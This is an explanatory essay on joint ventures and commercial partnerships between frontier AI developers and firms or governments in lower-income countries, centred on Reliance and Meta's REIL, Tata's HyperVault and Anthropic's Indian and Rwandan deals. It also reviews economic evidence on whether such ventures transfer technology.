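# Joint ventures between frontier AI developers and firms in lower-income countries

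## The parties and what each one wants

Frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, are signing long-term agreements with firms and governments in poorer countries. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The other party may be a large business group, like Tata in India, or a government, as in Rwanda. Some agreements set up a joint venture, which is a separate company owned by two or more firms that share its capital, control, profits and losses. Meta has one with Reliance, another Indian group. The term "partnership" is broader and covers any lasting agreement to work together, with or without a jointly owned company.

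Supporters expect these deals to bring technology, jobs and bargaining power to the host country. Critics expect foreign companies to take the value abroad and host governments to lose control of a technology they will come to depend on. Both views start from the fact that a few companies have technology most countries cannot build for themselves.

### What a frontier model takes to build

During training, computers process very large amounts of text, images or other material and adjust the numbers inside an AI model, called its weights, until it produces useful output. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which is why many developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. At the frontier, training and inference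 both happen in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or an operator and run hardware specialised for AI.

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) puts their price at $220 million or more each.

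Large AI data centres also need a lot of electricity. In November 2026, the largest in operation was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware alone could draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

A typical one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) site costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The five largest American cloud and data-centre companies will together spend more than $750 billion in 2026, according to figures the World Bank compiled. That exceeds Bangladesh's annual output of about $458 billion.

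Frontier AI developers spend much of their money finding out what works. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A competitor that already knew the results could avoid much of that spending. This know-how would therefore be very valuable to a local partner, but it also gives the developer a reason to withhold it.

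### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including machines located abroad. A new data centre in Mumbai or Nairobi can therefore increase the host country's share of computing power while an American company decides what runs there.

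Lower-income countries are those that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, based on gross national income (GNI) per head. The Bank updates the classification every July. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds in force until June 2027, and *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026) lists India and Kenya as lower-middle-income and Rwanda as low-income. The last column of the table comes from the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). That column covers only co-location data centres, which rent space and power to other companies, so it excludes most of the data centres that the largest cloud companies build for themselves.

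| Income class | GNI per head, 2025 | Examples | Share of world co-location capacity, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $1,175 or less | Rwanda | under 0.1% |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya | 5% |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Viet Nam, Philippines | 18% |
| High | above $14,375 | United States | 77% |

Countries move between income classes. Viet Nam and the Philippines became upper-middle-income only in July 2026, so the 2025 capacity figures still count them as lower-middle-income. Togo left the low-income class mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026). Income per head is also a poor guide to bargaining strength. India is poor per head but can offer a market that developers want, which Rwanda cannot.

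### What developers seek

The first thing developers want is users. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, the most outside the United States, and Anthropic announced that India had become the second-largest market for its Claude models (Fortune, *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit*, 2026). Middle-income countries generated over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank. Many of these users presumably pay little or nothing, so their number is a better guide to the revenue developers hope for than to what developers earn now.

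A joint venture can give an AI developer data as well as users. AI models tend to improve with larger data sets and wider use, and most training data is still in English. An Indian telephone company or a Kenyan hospital network may hold text and speech in other languages, which a Californian developer cannot easily get elsewhere. The contract determines whether the developer may train on this data.

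Developers also want to hire engineers. According to data cited by the World Bank, which exclude China, India had about 50,000 leading AI authors and inventors in 2025, second to the United States with about 220,000. From 2011 to 2024, India lost a net average of roughly 200 a month, while the United States had a net gain of almost the same size. A developer can hire such people where they live, for instance through the office Anthropic opened in Bengaluru, or recruit them to move.

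Sites and power matter more as the big cloud companies expand abroad. IFC's *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026), from the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, describes developing countries as increasingly important locations for these companies' data centres. LatestLY's *India's AI Opportunity Is Amazing* (2026) reported that OpenAI will be the first customer of HyperVault, the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services. The arrangement starts at 100 megawatts and could grow to a gigawatt, which would rival the largest AI site running today. The other 900 megawatts are only a possibility so far, and a large data-centre project in Kenya has stalled.

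Developers also want political goodwill, because governments issue permits, write the rules on data and buy software for schools and hospitals. The organisers of the Delhi summit expected more than 20 heads of state and government, and the AI companies used the week to advertise their growth outside the West. A local partner presumably makes it easier for a developer to get such leaders to listen.

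### What the host side seeks

A country hardly needs a joint venture to get basic access to AI, such as a chatbot. According to the World Bank, the price of processing a million tokens (fragments of text) with a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run an open-weight model.

The low-cost option of using open models may get worse, though. Their share of notable new releases fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025, and Meta, once a leading supplier, recently released Muse Spark as a closed model. Older open models remain available, but they are a weak substitute in fraud detection or cyberdefence, where attackers keep upgrading their tools. A deal with a developer can secure access to newer models, along with computing capacity inside the country, training, investment and perhaps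 some say over how the technology develops.

The World Bank considers it unrealistic for most developing countries to build a frontier model in the near future. It advises them to adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local languages, institutions and data, while avoiding dependence on a single supplier. A partnership could help with that adaptation, but it could also create that dependence.

Groups within the host country want different things. The local firm wants profit. For Tata, OpenAI is the first customer for a new line of business, and the two companies also plan to train workers and build what they call sovereign AI capabilities. Such a firm has some reason to prefer an exclusive deal, since a model gives it little advantage if its competitors can get it on the same terms.

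A government wants better services, skills and investment, and the credit for them. Under Rwanda's three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the company will support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its work against malaria and maternal deaths. It will also work with government software developers and in education. The Government of Rwanda presents the agreement as a way to fit technical support, capacity building and the use of AI to its own development priorities. It is therefore claiming a say over how Rwanda uses Anthropic's models, but not over their design.

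The population wants good clinics and schools, decent work, affordable electricity and some protection for its data. It may do well overall. The World Bank (2026) estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies and puts 4.5% of jobs there at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. But call-centre workers face more risk than the average, because AI is especially well suited to customer service, data entry and transcription. These jobs have long given poorer countries a way into the world's service trade. An outsourcing firm that signs with a developer might raise its profits by employing fewer people, and its government might still collect more tax.

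Electricity can also divide the parties. The World Bank warns that exclusive contracts between data-centre operators and governments may secure resources at the expense of nearby communities, which could face worse power cuts and higher bills. A claim that "India gains" can therefore be true for a company's shareholders but not for households near its data centre. The World Bank also warns that AI makes mass surveillance and the monitoring of opponents cheaper, which some governments will count as a benefit. A minister's signature shows that the minister expected the deal to be worthwhile, which is some evidence, but far from proof, that it serves the public's interest.

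### Three motives for sharing AI's benefits

Development agencies, United Nations bodies and the developers' home governments also have views on how far AI should spread. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) group the reasons for widening access under three motives in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Development agencies tend to want inclusive growth. Without intervention, the gains from AI may go mainly to people in rich countries, and to owners of capital more than workers. Technological self-determination is more prominent at the United Nations. Its advocates worry that most countries will run their economies and public services on foreign systems they have little influence over, and want those countries to be able to shape the technology. The states where frontier developers have their headquarters, chiefly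 the United States and China, have geopolitical aims. They may use access to AI to win partners and markets, get help enforcing export controls, or persuade other countries to accept their preferred rules. Some of those rules, such as international safety standards, could benefit everyone.

The motives call for different kinds of deal. Cheap access to existing models may be enough for growth, whereas self-determination requires chips, data and trained people. Money is the most flexible thing to share, but Clare, Manning and Dennis note in a summary of the report that it may do little for a country that wants to help develop AI. The motives can also conflict. If a host government comes to depend on a foreign supplier, a believer in self-determination will call the deal a failure, while a strategist in the supplier's home country may see that dependence as the goal. Dennis and colleagues make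 this point about coercion in particular, observing that the same leverage looks harmful to one side and useful to the other.

They also question whether deliberate sharing is needed at all, since markets might spread AI anyway. People in over 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times. This doubt applies with some force to commercial ventures, because a developer enters them to make money and might otherwise have made ordinary sales. A venture deserves credit only for access, skills and investment that the country would not have had without it.

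### The five questions in dispute

Supporters and critics disagree on five questions, and the answer to each may differ for the local firm, its government and the population.

1. Does the venture transfer technology, in the sense that know-how passes to a local firm which can then use it without the foreign partner?
2. Is it extraction? That is, does value leave the country on terms that give it an unfairly small share?
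3. Does it open the way to coercion, by letting the developer or its home government demand compliance under threat of making the host worse off than some stated baseline?
4. What happens to AI sovereignty, the state's ability to decide how people use AI on its territory and to keep it running against a foreign party's wishes?
5. How far does the deal tie the country's technology, rules or diplomacy to the bloc around the United States or the one around China?

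## What makes a partnership a joint venture

Companies use the word "partnership" for very different contracts. Meta owns part of a new company in India, OpenAI has agreed to rent computing capacity there, and Anthropic sells its models with the help of Indian software firms. The Indian partners get different rights in each case, so a criticism of one deal may not apply to the others.

Because a joint venture is a separate company, it can employ people, sign contracts and hold property in its own name. Its owners normally split profits and losses in proportion to their shares. Each owner also has some say in how the company operates, unlike a firm that only invests money.

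Definitions of a joint venture differ on how much control each partner must have. Accountants call a company a joint venture only if its owners have joint control, meaning that all the controlling partners must agree on important decisions. Managers and journalists use the term for almost any company that two firms set up together, even if one of them can outvote the other. A company with two equal owners usually meets both definitions. A company split 70:30 meets the accountants' definition only if the owners' contract requires both to agree on important decisions.

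### Other forms of deal

Most agreements with AI developers are simpler than joint ventures. Under a reseller agreement, a local firm sells the developer's service to its own customers and keeps a margin or commission. A licence lets a firm use a technology, and perhaps modify it, on stated terms. In a customer contract, either side can be the buyer. For example, an Indian bank may buy access to a model, or a developer may rent space in an Indian data centre.

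A developer can also buy a minority stake in an existing business. In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) paid $5.7 billion for about 10% of Jio Platforms, Reliance's telecoms and digital services company, according to The Indian Express' *Reliance Industries restructures AI arm, Meta picks up 30% stake*. Reliance kept control of Jio. Finally, a developer can open its own office without a partner, as Anthropic did in Bengaluru.

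The table gives the usual terms, though a contract can depart from any of them.

| Form | Ownership | Control of the board | Rights to the technology | Losses | What remains at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint venture | Partners own a new company together | Partners share it, not always equally | The company has what the partners license or sell to it | Partners lose up to the capital they put in | A company with staff and customers, perhaps without the licensed technology |
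| Reseller agreement | Each firm stays separate | No shared board | The reseller may sell access | Each firm bears its own | The reseller's customers and skills |
| Licence | Each firm stays separate | No shared board | The licensee may use the technology within set limits | The licensee bears those of its own business | Whatever rights the licence makes permanent |
| Customer contract | Each firm stays separate | No shared board | The customer may use the service | The supplier bears those of running the service | The supplier's facilities |
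| Minority investment | The investor holds under half of a company | Other owners, though the investor may get a seat | The shares alone give none | The investor can lose its stake | The company, with a new shareholder |
| Wholly owned office | The developer owns everything | The developer | The developer keeps them | The developer bears them | Former employees' skills |

Two companies can use several of these forms at once. Besides its Jio shares and its joint venture, Meta has an agreement with Reliance for a 168-megawatt data centre at Jamnagar in Gujarat (Business Today, *Meta and Reliance partner to build AI enabled data centre in India*, June 2026).

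### Reliance and Meta

Reliance Industries is India's largest private-sector company, with businesses in oil refining, retail and telecoms. On 29 August 2025 its board approved a joint venture with Meta to develop and sell AI services for businesses. They committed about 8.55 billion rupees (then about $100 million), with Reliance supplying 70% and Meta 30%. According to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta Partner for Enterprise AI Solutions for India* (2025), Meta would bring its engineering knowledge of Llama, its family of open-weight models, and Reliance would bring its ability to deliver products and its access to thousands of Indian businesses.

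Meta's *Accelerating India’s AI Adoption* announced only an "intent to form" a company, and the partners still needed regulatory approval. On 24 October, Reliance Intelligence, a Reliance subsidiary, incorporated Reliance Enterprise Intelligence Limited (REIL) and agreed to invest the first 20 million rupees. Reliance owned all of REIL for the next four months.

The partners had expected to complete the deal by the end of 2025, but Meta became a shareholder only on 25 February 2026. Reliance Industries' stock exchange filing, *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the Securities and Exchange Board of India* (2026), reports that REIL issued about 853 million new shares that day at ten rupees each. Reliance Intelligence bought 5.97 billion rupees' worth, and Facebook Overseas, a Meta subsidiary, bought 2.57 billion rupees' worth. With the shares from October, this gave Reliance exactly 70% of REIL.

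Meta and Reliance paid the same price per share. In some joint ventures, the technology company receives part of its stake in return for know-how, so it invests less money than its stake would suggest. Meta does not appear to have received such a discount. If REIL pays Meta for technology, the payments are presumably covered by a separate agreement. If the venture failed completely, Meta would lose its investment of 2.57 billion rupees (about $27 million at the March 2026 exchange rate), and Reliance would lose more than twice as much.

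REIL appointed its first chief executive, Parminder Singh, on 23 April 2026, almost eight months after the announcement. Singh had worked at Google, Apple, Twitter and IBM. In Reliance Industries' *Reliance Enterprise Intelligence Limited Appoints Parminder Singh as Chief Executive Officer* (2026), Akash Ambani, who chairs Reliance's telecoms company, called the appointment a first step towards assembling a team.

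### What the venture sells

The partners planned two products. One was a platform on which a business could adapt, run and supervise AI models for work such as customer service or software development. The other was a set of ready-made tools, some for particular industries and some for tasks that most companies share, such as finance and marketing.

There is little public evidence of sales so far. Reliance Industries' *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) show that REIL had a total income of 55 million rupees, or about $580,000, in the period to 31 March 2026. By then the company had held its full capital for about five weeks. A deposit of 8.55 billion rupees at 7% a year would earn roughly 55 million in that time, so all of the income may have been interest. Reliance named no customers when it announced Singh's appointment in April. In October, *গুগল, মেটা ও রিলায়েন্স*, a profile in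 the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, still described the Llama products as a plan and named no customers.

It is also unclear which Meta models REIL sells. The April announcement referred to "Meta's AI capabilities" without mentioning Llama. Two months later, Reliance told shareholders that the venture uses Llama to serve Indian businesses, but did not specify a version (Reliance Industries, *Transcript- RIL AGM*, 2026). Neither partner has published the licence under which REIL uses Meta's models.

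Meta has moved on to a newer family of models called Muse. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta first released Muse Spark as a closed model, then published the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta calls this version the most capable American open-weight model to date. It is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

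REIL could run Muse Spark Open without much difficulty. Two high-end Apple desktop computers are enough for a single copy, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, although serving many businesses at once would take far more hardware. However, any company that takes in more than $20 million a year, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate commercial licence with Meta before it sells access to the model as an online service, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

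REIL's own income is far below that limit, but Reliance took in $124 billion in its last financial year. As a 70% subsidiary, REIL would almost certainly count as an affiliate, and its planned platform looks like the kind of service the rule covers. REIL would therefore need Meta's permission to sell access to Muse Spark Open, although a small independent competitor would not. The joint venture agreement may already grant that permission. If it doesn't, Meta has some control over REIL's main product that does not depend on its 30% stake. DeepSeek releases models under licences with no such revenue limit, so REIL could use those instead if its agreement with Meta allows competitors' models.

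### Why 70% of the shares may not bring control

Reliance holds 70% of REIL, so it can win any ordinary shareholder vote, and a majority owner normally chooses most of the directors. But changing a company's articles of association (its internal rules) takes a special resolution, which under India's Companies Act requires three-quarters of the votes cast. Meta can therefore block such a change even if the contract gives it no veto.

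Joint venture agreements often add vetoes over other matters, such as the annual budget, new share issues or a sale of the business. If Meta could veto most important business decisions, the two companies would have joint control in the accountants' sense. But Reliance has evidently judged that it controls REIL alone. It lists REIL as a subsidiary in its accounts, whereas it classes Sintex Industries, a textile company in which it also holds 70%, as a joint venture under accounting standards. Any vetoes Meta has are therefore more likely to protect its investment than to let it direct the business.

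REIL is a joint venture in the everyday sense, but for accounting purposes it is a Reliance subsidiary. This distinction matters less than what REIL controls. Meta owns the models, so REIL's directors can decide only how to use what Meta makes available to them. They could not sell Muse Wonder to Indian banks, for example, unless Meta agreed.

Updates raise a similar problem. When Meta announced the venture, it said that its continuing improvements to its models would help bring the latest technology to Indian businesses. REIL's customers will presumably expect those improvements, because competitors can offer newer models from other developers. A model that was good enough in 2025 may be hard to sell by 2027. Unless Meta has promised REIL later models for a fixed period, it can weaken the venture by not supplying them.

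Open weights give Reliance some protection, and a much stronger position than a firm that can use a model only through the developer's own computers. Once REIL has copied a model onto Indian servers, Meta cannot switch it off remotely. As long as the licence remains valid, REIL could keep serving its customers, adapt the model to Indian languages and hire engineers who understand it. Reliance has also promised its customers "full model transparency and portability", which should make it easier for them to change supplier.

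Meta depends on Reliance too. Reliance Intelligence, which Reliance owns outright, is building the computing facilities at Jamnagar and expects to open the first 120 megawatts by the end of 2026. REIL will probably run much of its service there. Reliance also has the telecoms network and most of the customer relationships. At the end of March, REIL had little beyond its capital, so either parent could leave it short of something essential. Each parent could also take profit out of REIL before the owners divide it, by charging it for supplies.

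The terms for ending the agreement matter a lot. They might allow one partner to buy out the other after a dispute, or let Meta withdraw its licence if a competitor bought a stake in REIL. A buyout would be worth much less to Reliance if REIL lost the right to sell Meta's models at the same time.

None of these terms is public. Reliance and Meta have disclosed the capital, the shares and the general purpose of the venture, but not the following:

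- how many directors each side appoints, and what Meta can veto
- which models the licence covers, what REIL pays for them and whether it receives later versions
- whether REIL may sell models from other developers
- who owns the models that REIL adapts, and whether Meta may train on its customers' data
- what happens to the licence, the staff and the customers if a partner leaves

The partners have also changed the agreement at least once. In August 2025, Reliance Industries' *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the Securities and Exchange Board of India* (2025) named Meta Platforms, the American parent company, as the other party. By October, a further filing under the same title referred to an "amended and restated" agreement with a subsidiary, Facebook Overseas. Using a subsidiary is common, but Reliance would want a guarantee from the parent company, since a holding company may own very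 little of the technology that the venture needs.

### OpenAI and Tata

OpenAI's agreement with the Tata group is more ambitious than REIL, but OpenAI has no reported share in HyperVault, the data-centre company that will supply its computing power. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) set up HyperVault, and the other investor is TPG, an American private-equity firm that has committed $1 billion and will hold between 27.5% and 49%, according to The Telegraph India. HyperVault may well be a joint venture between TCS and TPG, but OpenAI is only its first customer.

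If construction runs late or the data centre is half empty, TCS and TPG would ordinarily bear the loss, and OpenAI would owe only what it had agreed to pay. So far, OpenAI has committed to 100 megawatts of a possible gigawatt. The companies have not published the price, the length of the contract or whether OpenAI must pay for capacity it does not use.

HyperVault now plans a campus large enough for the full gigawatt. *Tatas' HyperVault to build India’s Largest 1GW AI Data Centre in Hyderabad* (Deccan Chronicle, 5 September 2026) reported a 250-acre site and an investment of 700 billion rupees. The announcement is evidence that Tata intends to build, but OpenAI has still firmly committed to only a tenth of the planned capacity, and HyperVault could fill the rest with other customers.

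The planned investment of about $7.4 billion also suggests that customers will own most of the chips, since Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI site at $38 billion. Tata's figure presumably covers the land, buildings, power and cooling, and little of the computing hardware. In that case, if OpenAI left, HyperVault would keep a valuable building with a large power connection, but perhaps few of the machines inside it.

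Besides selling computing power to OpenAI, Tata companies will buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, starting with hundreds of thousands of employees. TCS and OpenAI will also develop AI products for particular industries, sell them together to other businesses and help install them. Without a joint company, the contract has to specify who owns these products, and those terms are also private.

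### Anthropic, TCS and Infosys

TCS signed a similar commercial agreement with Anthropic in June 2026. It became a "Global Premier Partner", a title in Anthropic's network of firms that help businesses adopt its Claude models. Financial Express reported that TCS will set up a business unit for Claude, license the software for 50,000 of its own employees and sell jointly with Anthropic in sectors including banking and healthcare. It will also offer courses and certificates in using Claude. The business unit belongs to TCS, and the two firms did not announce a jointly owned company. The deal combines a customer contract with something close to a reseller agreement.

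Anthropic had announced a collaboration with Infosys, another large Indian IT-services firm, in February. This too is an agreement between separate companies, in which Infosys combines Claude with its own AI platform, Topaz, to build products for telecoms companies and other regulated industries.

TCS gets no share of Anthropic's profits and no say over its models. If the agreement ended, TCS would keep its customers and thousands of employees who had learned to use Claude, and it could turn to OpenAI, which it already works with, for another model. Analysts told Financial Express that working with both companies would let TCS choose a platform to suit each customer. TCS may therefore be able to replace Anthropic more easily than REIL could replace Meta, even though Reliance owns most of REIL.

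### Why joint ventures are rare

The deals that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have made with Reliance, Tata and Infosys have produced only one new company jointly owned by a developer and an Indian firm, REIL. One reason is that developers seldom need a joint venture. They can sell their models over the internet, and India generally allows foreign companies to own software businesses outright. China, by contrast, required foreign carmakers to take a local partner for many years.

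Joint ventures are also slow to set up and awkward to leave. Reliance and Meta took six months to complete theirs, and partners must agree on budgets, managers and an exit. A reseller agreement avoids most of that. It also suits a firm like TCS, which wants to offer several developers' models and might lose that freedom in a venture with one of them. For developers that keep their weights private, a jointly owned company could create disputes about who may use the know-how shared with it.

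Frontier AI developers do accept the trouble of setting up a joint venture when a partner offers enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*, Anthropic is pursuing a $1.5 billion venture with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and others. OpenAI has raised more than $4 billion for one with investors including TPG, whose portfolio companies are potential customers. Anthropic's venture, the smaller of the two, has about fifteen times REIL's initial capital.

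Reliance has agreed equal terms with a different kind of partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Reliance's subsidiary Jio Platforms have agreed to put $240 million each into a company they will own equally, according to Mint's *Worth $480 million*. It will build AI products for large businesses, starting in the United States and Europe. Even with equal ownership, the two parents will license their technology to the new company. The venture will probably still need someone else's models, because Accenture is not a frontier developer either.

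Meta had unusual reasons to agree to REIL. It already gave away the weights of its Llama models, so a joint venture risked fewer secrets than it would have for OpenAI or Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, also said he wanted Meta to expand in business software, where Reliance could supply customers. The next such venture may be harder to negotiate because Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed, so the partner would be asking for a model that Meta does not give to anyone else.

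## Whether joint ventures transfer technology

Host governments usually want a share of a joint venture's profits, but they also hope that local firms will learn enough from the foreign partner to manage without it later. If a local firm can use the developer's model only while the contract lasts, it has bought a service and still depends on the developer.

The argument that a joint venture will transfer technology has three premises:

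1. The venture exposes local staff and suppliers to know-how.
2. They can absorb it.
3. They can later use it without the foreign partner.

The argument fails if any of these is false. For instance, an engineer could learn how to train a frontier model but be unable to use that knowledge at a firm that cannot afford the chips.

Economists have tested the argument mainly in manufacturing, using data on foreign direct investment, in which a company sets up or buys into a business abroad. They call it a "spillover" when local firms benefit and the foreign investor does not collect the full value of the benefit. Javorcik (2004), in *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, describes a Czech maker of aluminium castings that won its first contract with a multinational. The multinational's staff then visited for two days a month to improve the Czech firm's quality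 control. The firm later applied the same methods to products for other customers, and its defects fell. All three premises were true in this case, but one case does not show how often they are.

### Did the partner improve, or was it already good?

Firms with foreign partners tend to do better than firms without them, but this is weak evidence that joint ventures transfer technology, because foreign investors choose their partners carefully. *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) studied Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. The firms that foreign investors chose were larger, more productive and more inventive than average before the venture began, so they would have compared well with other firms even if they had learned nothing from it.

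Jiang and colleagues therefore compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm's productivity rises by 15% after it enters a joint venture, while productivity at firms without foreign partners rises by 8% over the same years. The venture's estimated effect is the difference, seven percentage points. This estimate excludes any productivity lead the firm had before the venture.

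Comparing firms that formed joint ventures with firms that didn't works only if both groups would have improved equally without the ventures. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups were already diverging. Jiang and colleagues found no systematic difference in productivity or patenting trends in up to seven years before each venture. Foreign companies might still have chosen partners that were about to improve for reasons the data don't show. The comparison also captures every benefit of a venture, such as new customers or easier credit, not only know-how.

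A study of Chinese cars, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to measuring know-how itself. Foreign carmakers had to form joint ventures to make cars in China, and could own at most 50% of them. Many of their Chinese partners also designed and sold their own cars. The study used ratings of nearly every model built in China from 2001 to 2014 to test whether these cars had the same strengths as the foreign partner's. For example, BMW's joint venture makes cars with strong engines, and one of Toyota's makes fuel-efficient cars. If know-how spreads through ventures, BMW's partner Brilliance should do relatively well on engines in its own cars, and Toyota's partner FAW on fuel economy.

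Bai and colleagues found that when a joint-venture car model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models in the same class scored 0.087 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese makers' models did. The link is small, but it is unlikely to exist because firms chose partners with similar strengths. Among ventures formed after 2000, the partners' strengths tended if anything to differ at first and became similar only later.

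### What partners gained

According to Jiang and colleagues, entering a joint venture raised the Chinese partner's productivity by about 7.3% on average and its patent applications by about 5%. Productivity is how much a firm produces from given amounts of labour and other inputs. Using a second method, which allows the effect to vary between firms, they estimated a productivity gain of 15%. These figures cover the Chinese parent company and exclude the joint venture itself, so they are fairly good evidence that local firms could use what they learned from the venture in the rest of their business.

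*The Spillover Effects of International Joint Ventures in China*, an NBER paper by Jiang and colleagues, estimates that partners of American companies gained roughly twice as much as partners of other foreign companies, although the estimate is imprecise. Jiang and colleagues think American firms passed on more or better technology because they tended to be closer to the technological frontier. This is encouraging for firms that sign with American AI developers. However, small and young firms gained more, which is less encouraging for large groups like Reliance and Tata.

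The effect on cars was smaller. The published version of *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai et al., 2025) attributes 8.3% of the quality improvement in the Chinese partners' own models to these ownership ties. Chinese car makers cut malfunction rates by more than 75% in this period, but most of the progress evidently had other causes. BYD, which the study classes as having no joint venture, has since become one of the world's largest producers of electric cars.

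Know-how spread mostly through workers and parts suppliers. In the 2023 version, Bai and colleagues estimated that workers moving from the ventures to the Chinese partners could explain up to 54% of the spillover, and shared parts suppliers up to 65%. The two channels overlap, so the figures add up to more than 100%. Patents mattered little, since only 27 of more than 10,000 patent transfers in the Chinese car industry came from a joint venture. A partner that negotiates hard over patents but has no engineers on the factory floor may therefore learn very little.

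### Suppliers and competitors

Firms that own no part of a venture can also learn from it. A foreign company has good reason to help its suppliers, since it benefits from better parts, and equally good reason to keep its methods from competitors.

Javorcik studied between 1,918 and 2,711 Lithuanian manufacturers a year from 1996 to 2000. An increase of one standard deviation in foreign-owned firms' share of output in the industries they supplied was associated with 15% higher output at each local supplier, for the same labour, capital and materials. The gains came from projects with both foreign and local owners. Projects with only foreign owners had no such effect.

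Javorcik and Spatareanu (2008), in *To Share or Not To Share*, found the same pattern among 13,129 firms in Romania between 1998 and 2003. A similar increase in jointly owned projects went with 4.4% higher productivity among local suppliers, while wholly foreign-owned projects again made no detectable difference. A likely reason is that local partners already know local suppliers and give them more of the work. Neither study tracks contracts, so part of the effect may come from larger orders rather than know-how.

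Foreign investment often hurts local competitors. Aitken and Harrison (1999), in *Do Domestic Firms Benefit From Direct Foreign Investment?*, found that it made purely domestic plants in Venezuela less productive. The usual explanation is that these plants lose customers to foreign-backed ones and must spread their fixed costs over fewer sales. Joint ventures captured all the gains from foreign investment, and the net effect on productivity was quite small. An earlier version, *Do domestic firms benefit from foreign direct investment?*, followed more than 4,000 firms from 1975 to 1989.

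Other studies disagree about the effect on competitors. In Indonesia, *Technology Transfer and Spillovers?* (Blomström and Sjöholm, 1999) found that domestic firms benefited regardless of the size of the foreign stake, but its data could not rule out lasting differences between firms as the explanation. In Romania, the full study in *To share or not to share* found that competitors were harmed, while an early draft covering only 1998 to 2000 found that they gained from wholly foreign-owned firms. In China, Jiang and colleagues found clear gains. Before 2002, each percentage-point increase in joint ventures' share of an industry's sales raised the productivity of the industry's other Chinese firms by about 0.9%.

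There is fairly good evidence that technology reaches the local partner, and reasonably good evidence that it reaches suppliers when ownership is shared. The evidence does not support a general claim that a venture will improve the whole local industry. But Javorcik and Spatareanu cite several studies showing that multinationals send better technology, and send it faster, to subsidiaries they own outright. A local shareholder makes it easier for know-how to leak, so the foreign partner brings less of it.

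### Four kinds of AI know-how

The AI ventures are too new for anyone to measure their effects in this way. Whether the manufacturing results apply to them depends on what a local firm hopes to learn. AI know-how comes in four main kinds:

- **Using a model** means choosing suitable tasks, writing good instructions, connecting the model to other software and checking its answers.
- **Adapting a model** means making it work better for a particular language, industry or customer. A firm might give it access to a hospital's guidelines, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. It also needs tests to show whether the changes helped.
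- **Running a model at scale** means answering many people's requests quickly and cheaply. Engineers must divide a large model among many chips, process requests in groups and keep the service going when machines fail.
- **Training a model** means building one from the start. The developer has to collect and filter the data, decide on the design, coordinate thousands of chips for weeks or months and then teach the model to follow instructions.

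A local firm most often encounters this know-how by buying a hosted service, in which the developer runs the model on computers it controls and the customer sends requests over the internet. The firm can also download an open-weight model, or its engineers can work with the developer's engineers on a joint project. Of the three, the joint project is most like a shared car factory. The table shows what a local firm can learn from each.

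| Know-how | Hosted service | Open-weight model | Shared engineering team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapting it | Partly, with tools the developer provides | Yes, within the licence | Yes, if local engineers do the work |
| Running it at scale | No | Yes, if the firm has the hardware and runs it itself | Only if the team runs the service |
| Training one from the start | No | Very little | Only if the developer lets the team take part |

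A hosted service transfers little beyond the first two rows of the table. TCS can train thousands of employees to use Claude without any of them learning how Anthropic serves it to millions of people. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but customers normally cannot download the result. If the contract ends, the customer keeps its examples and tests but loses the adapted model.

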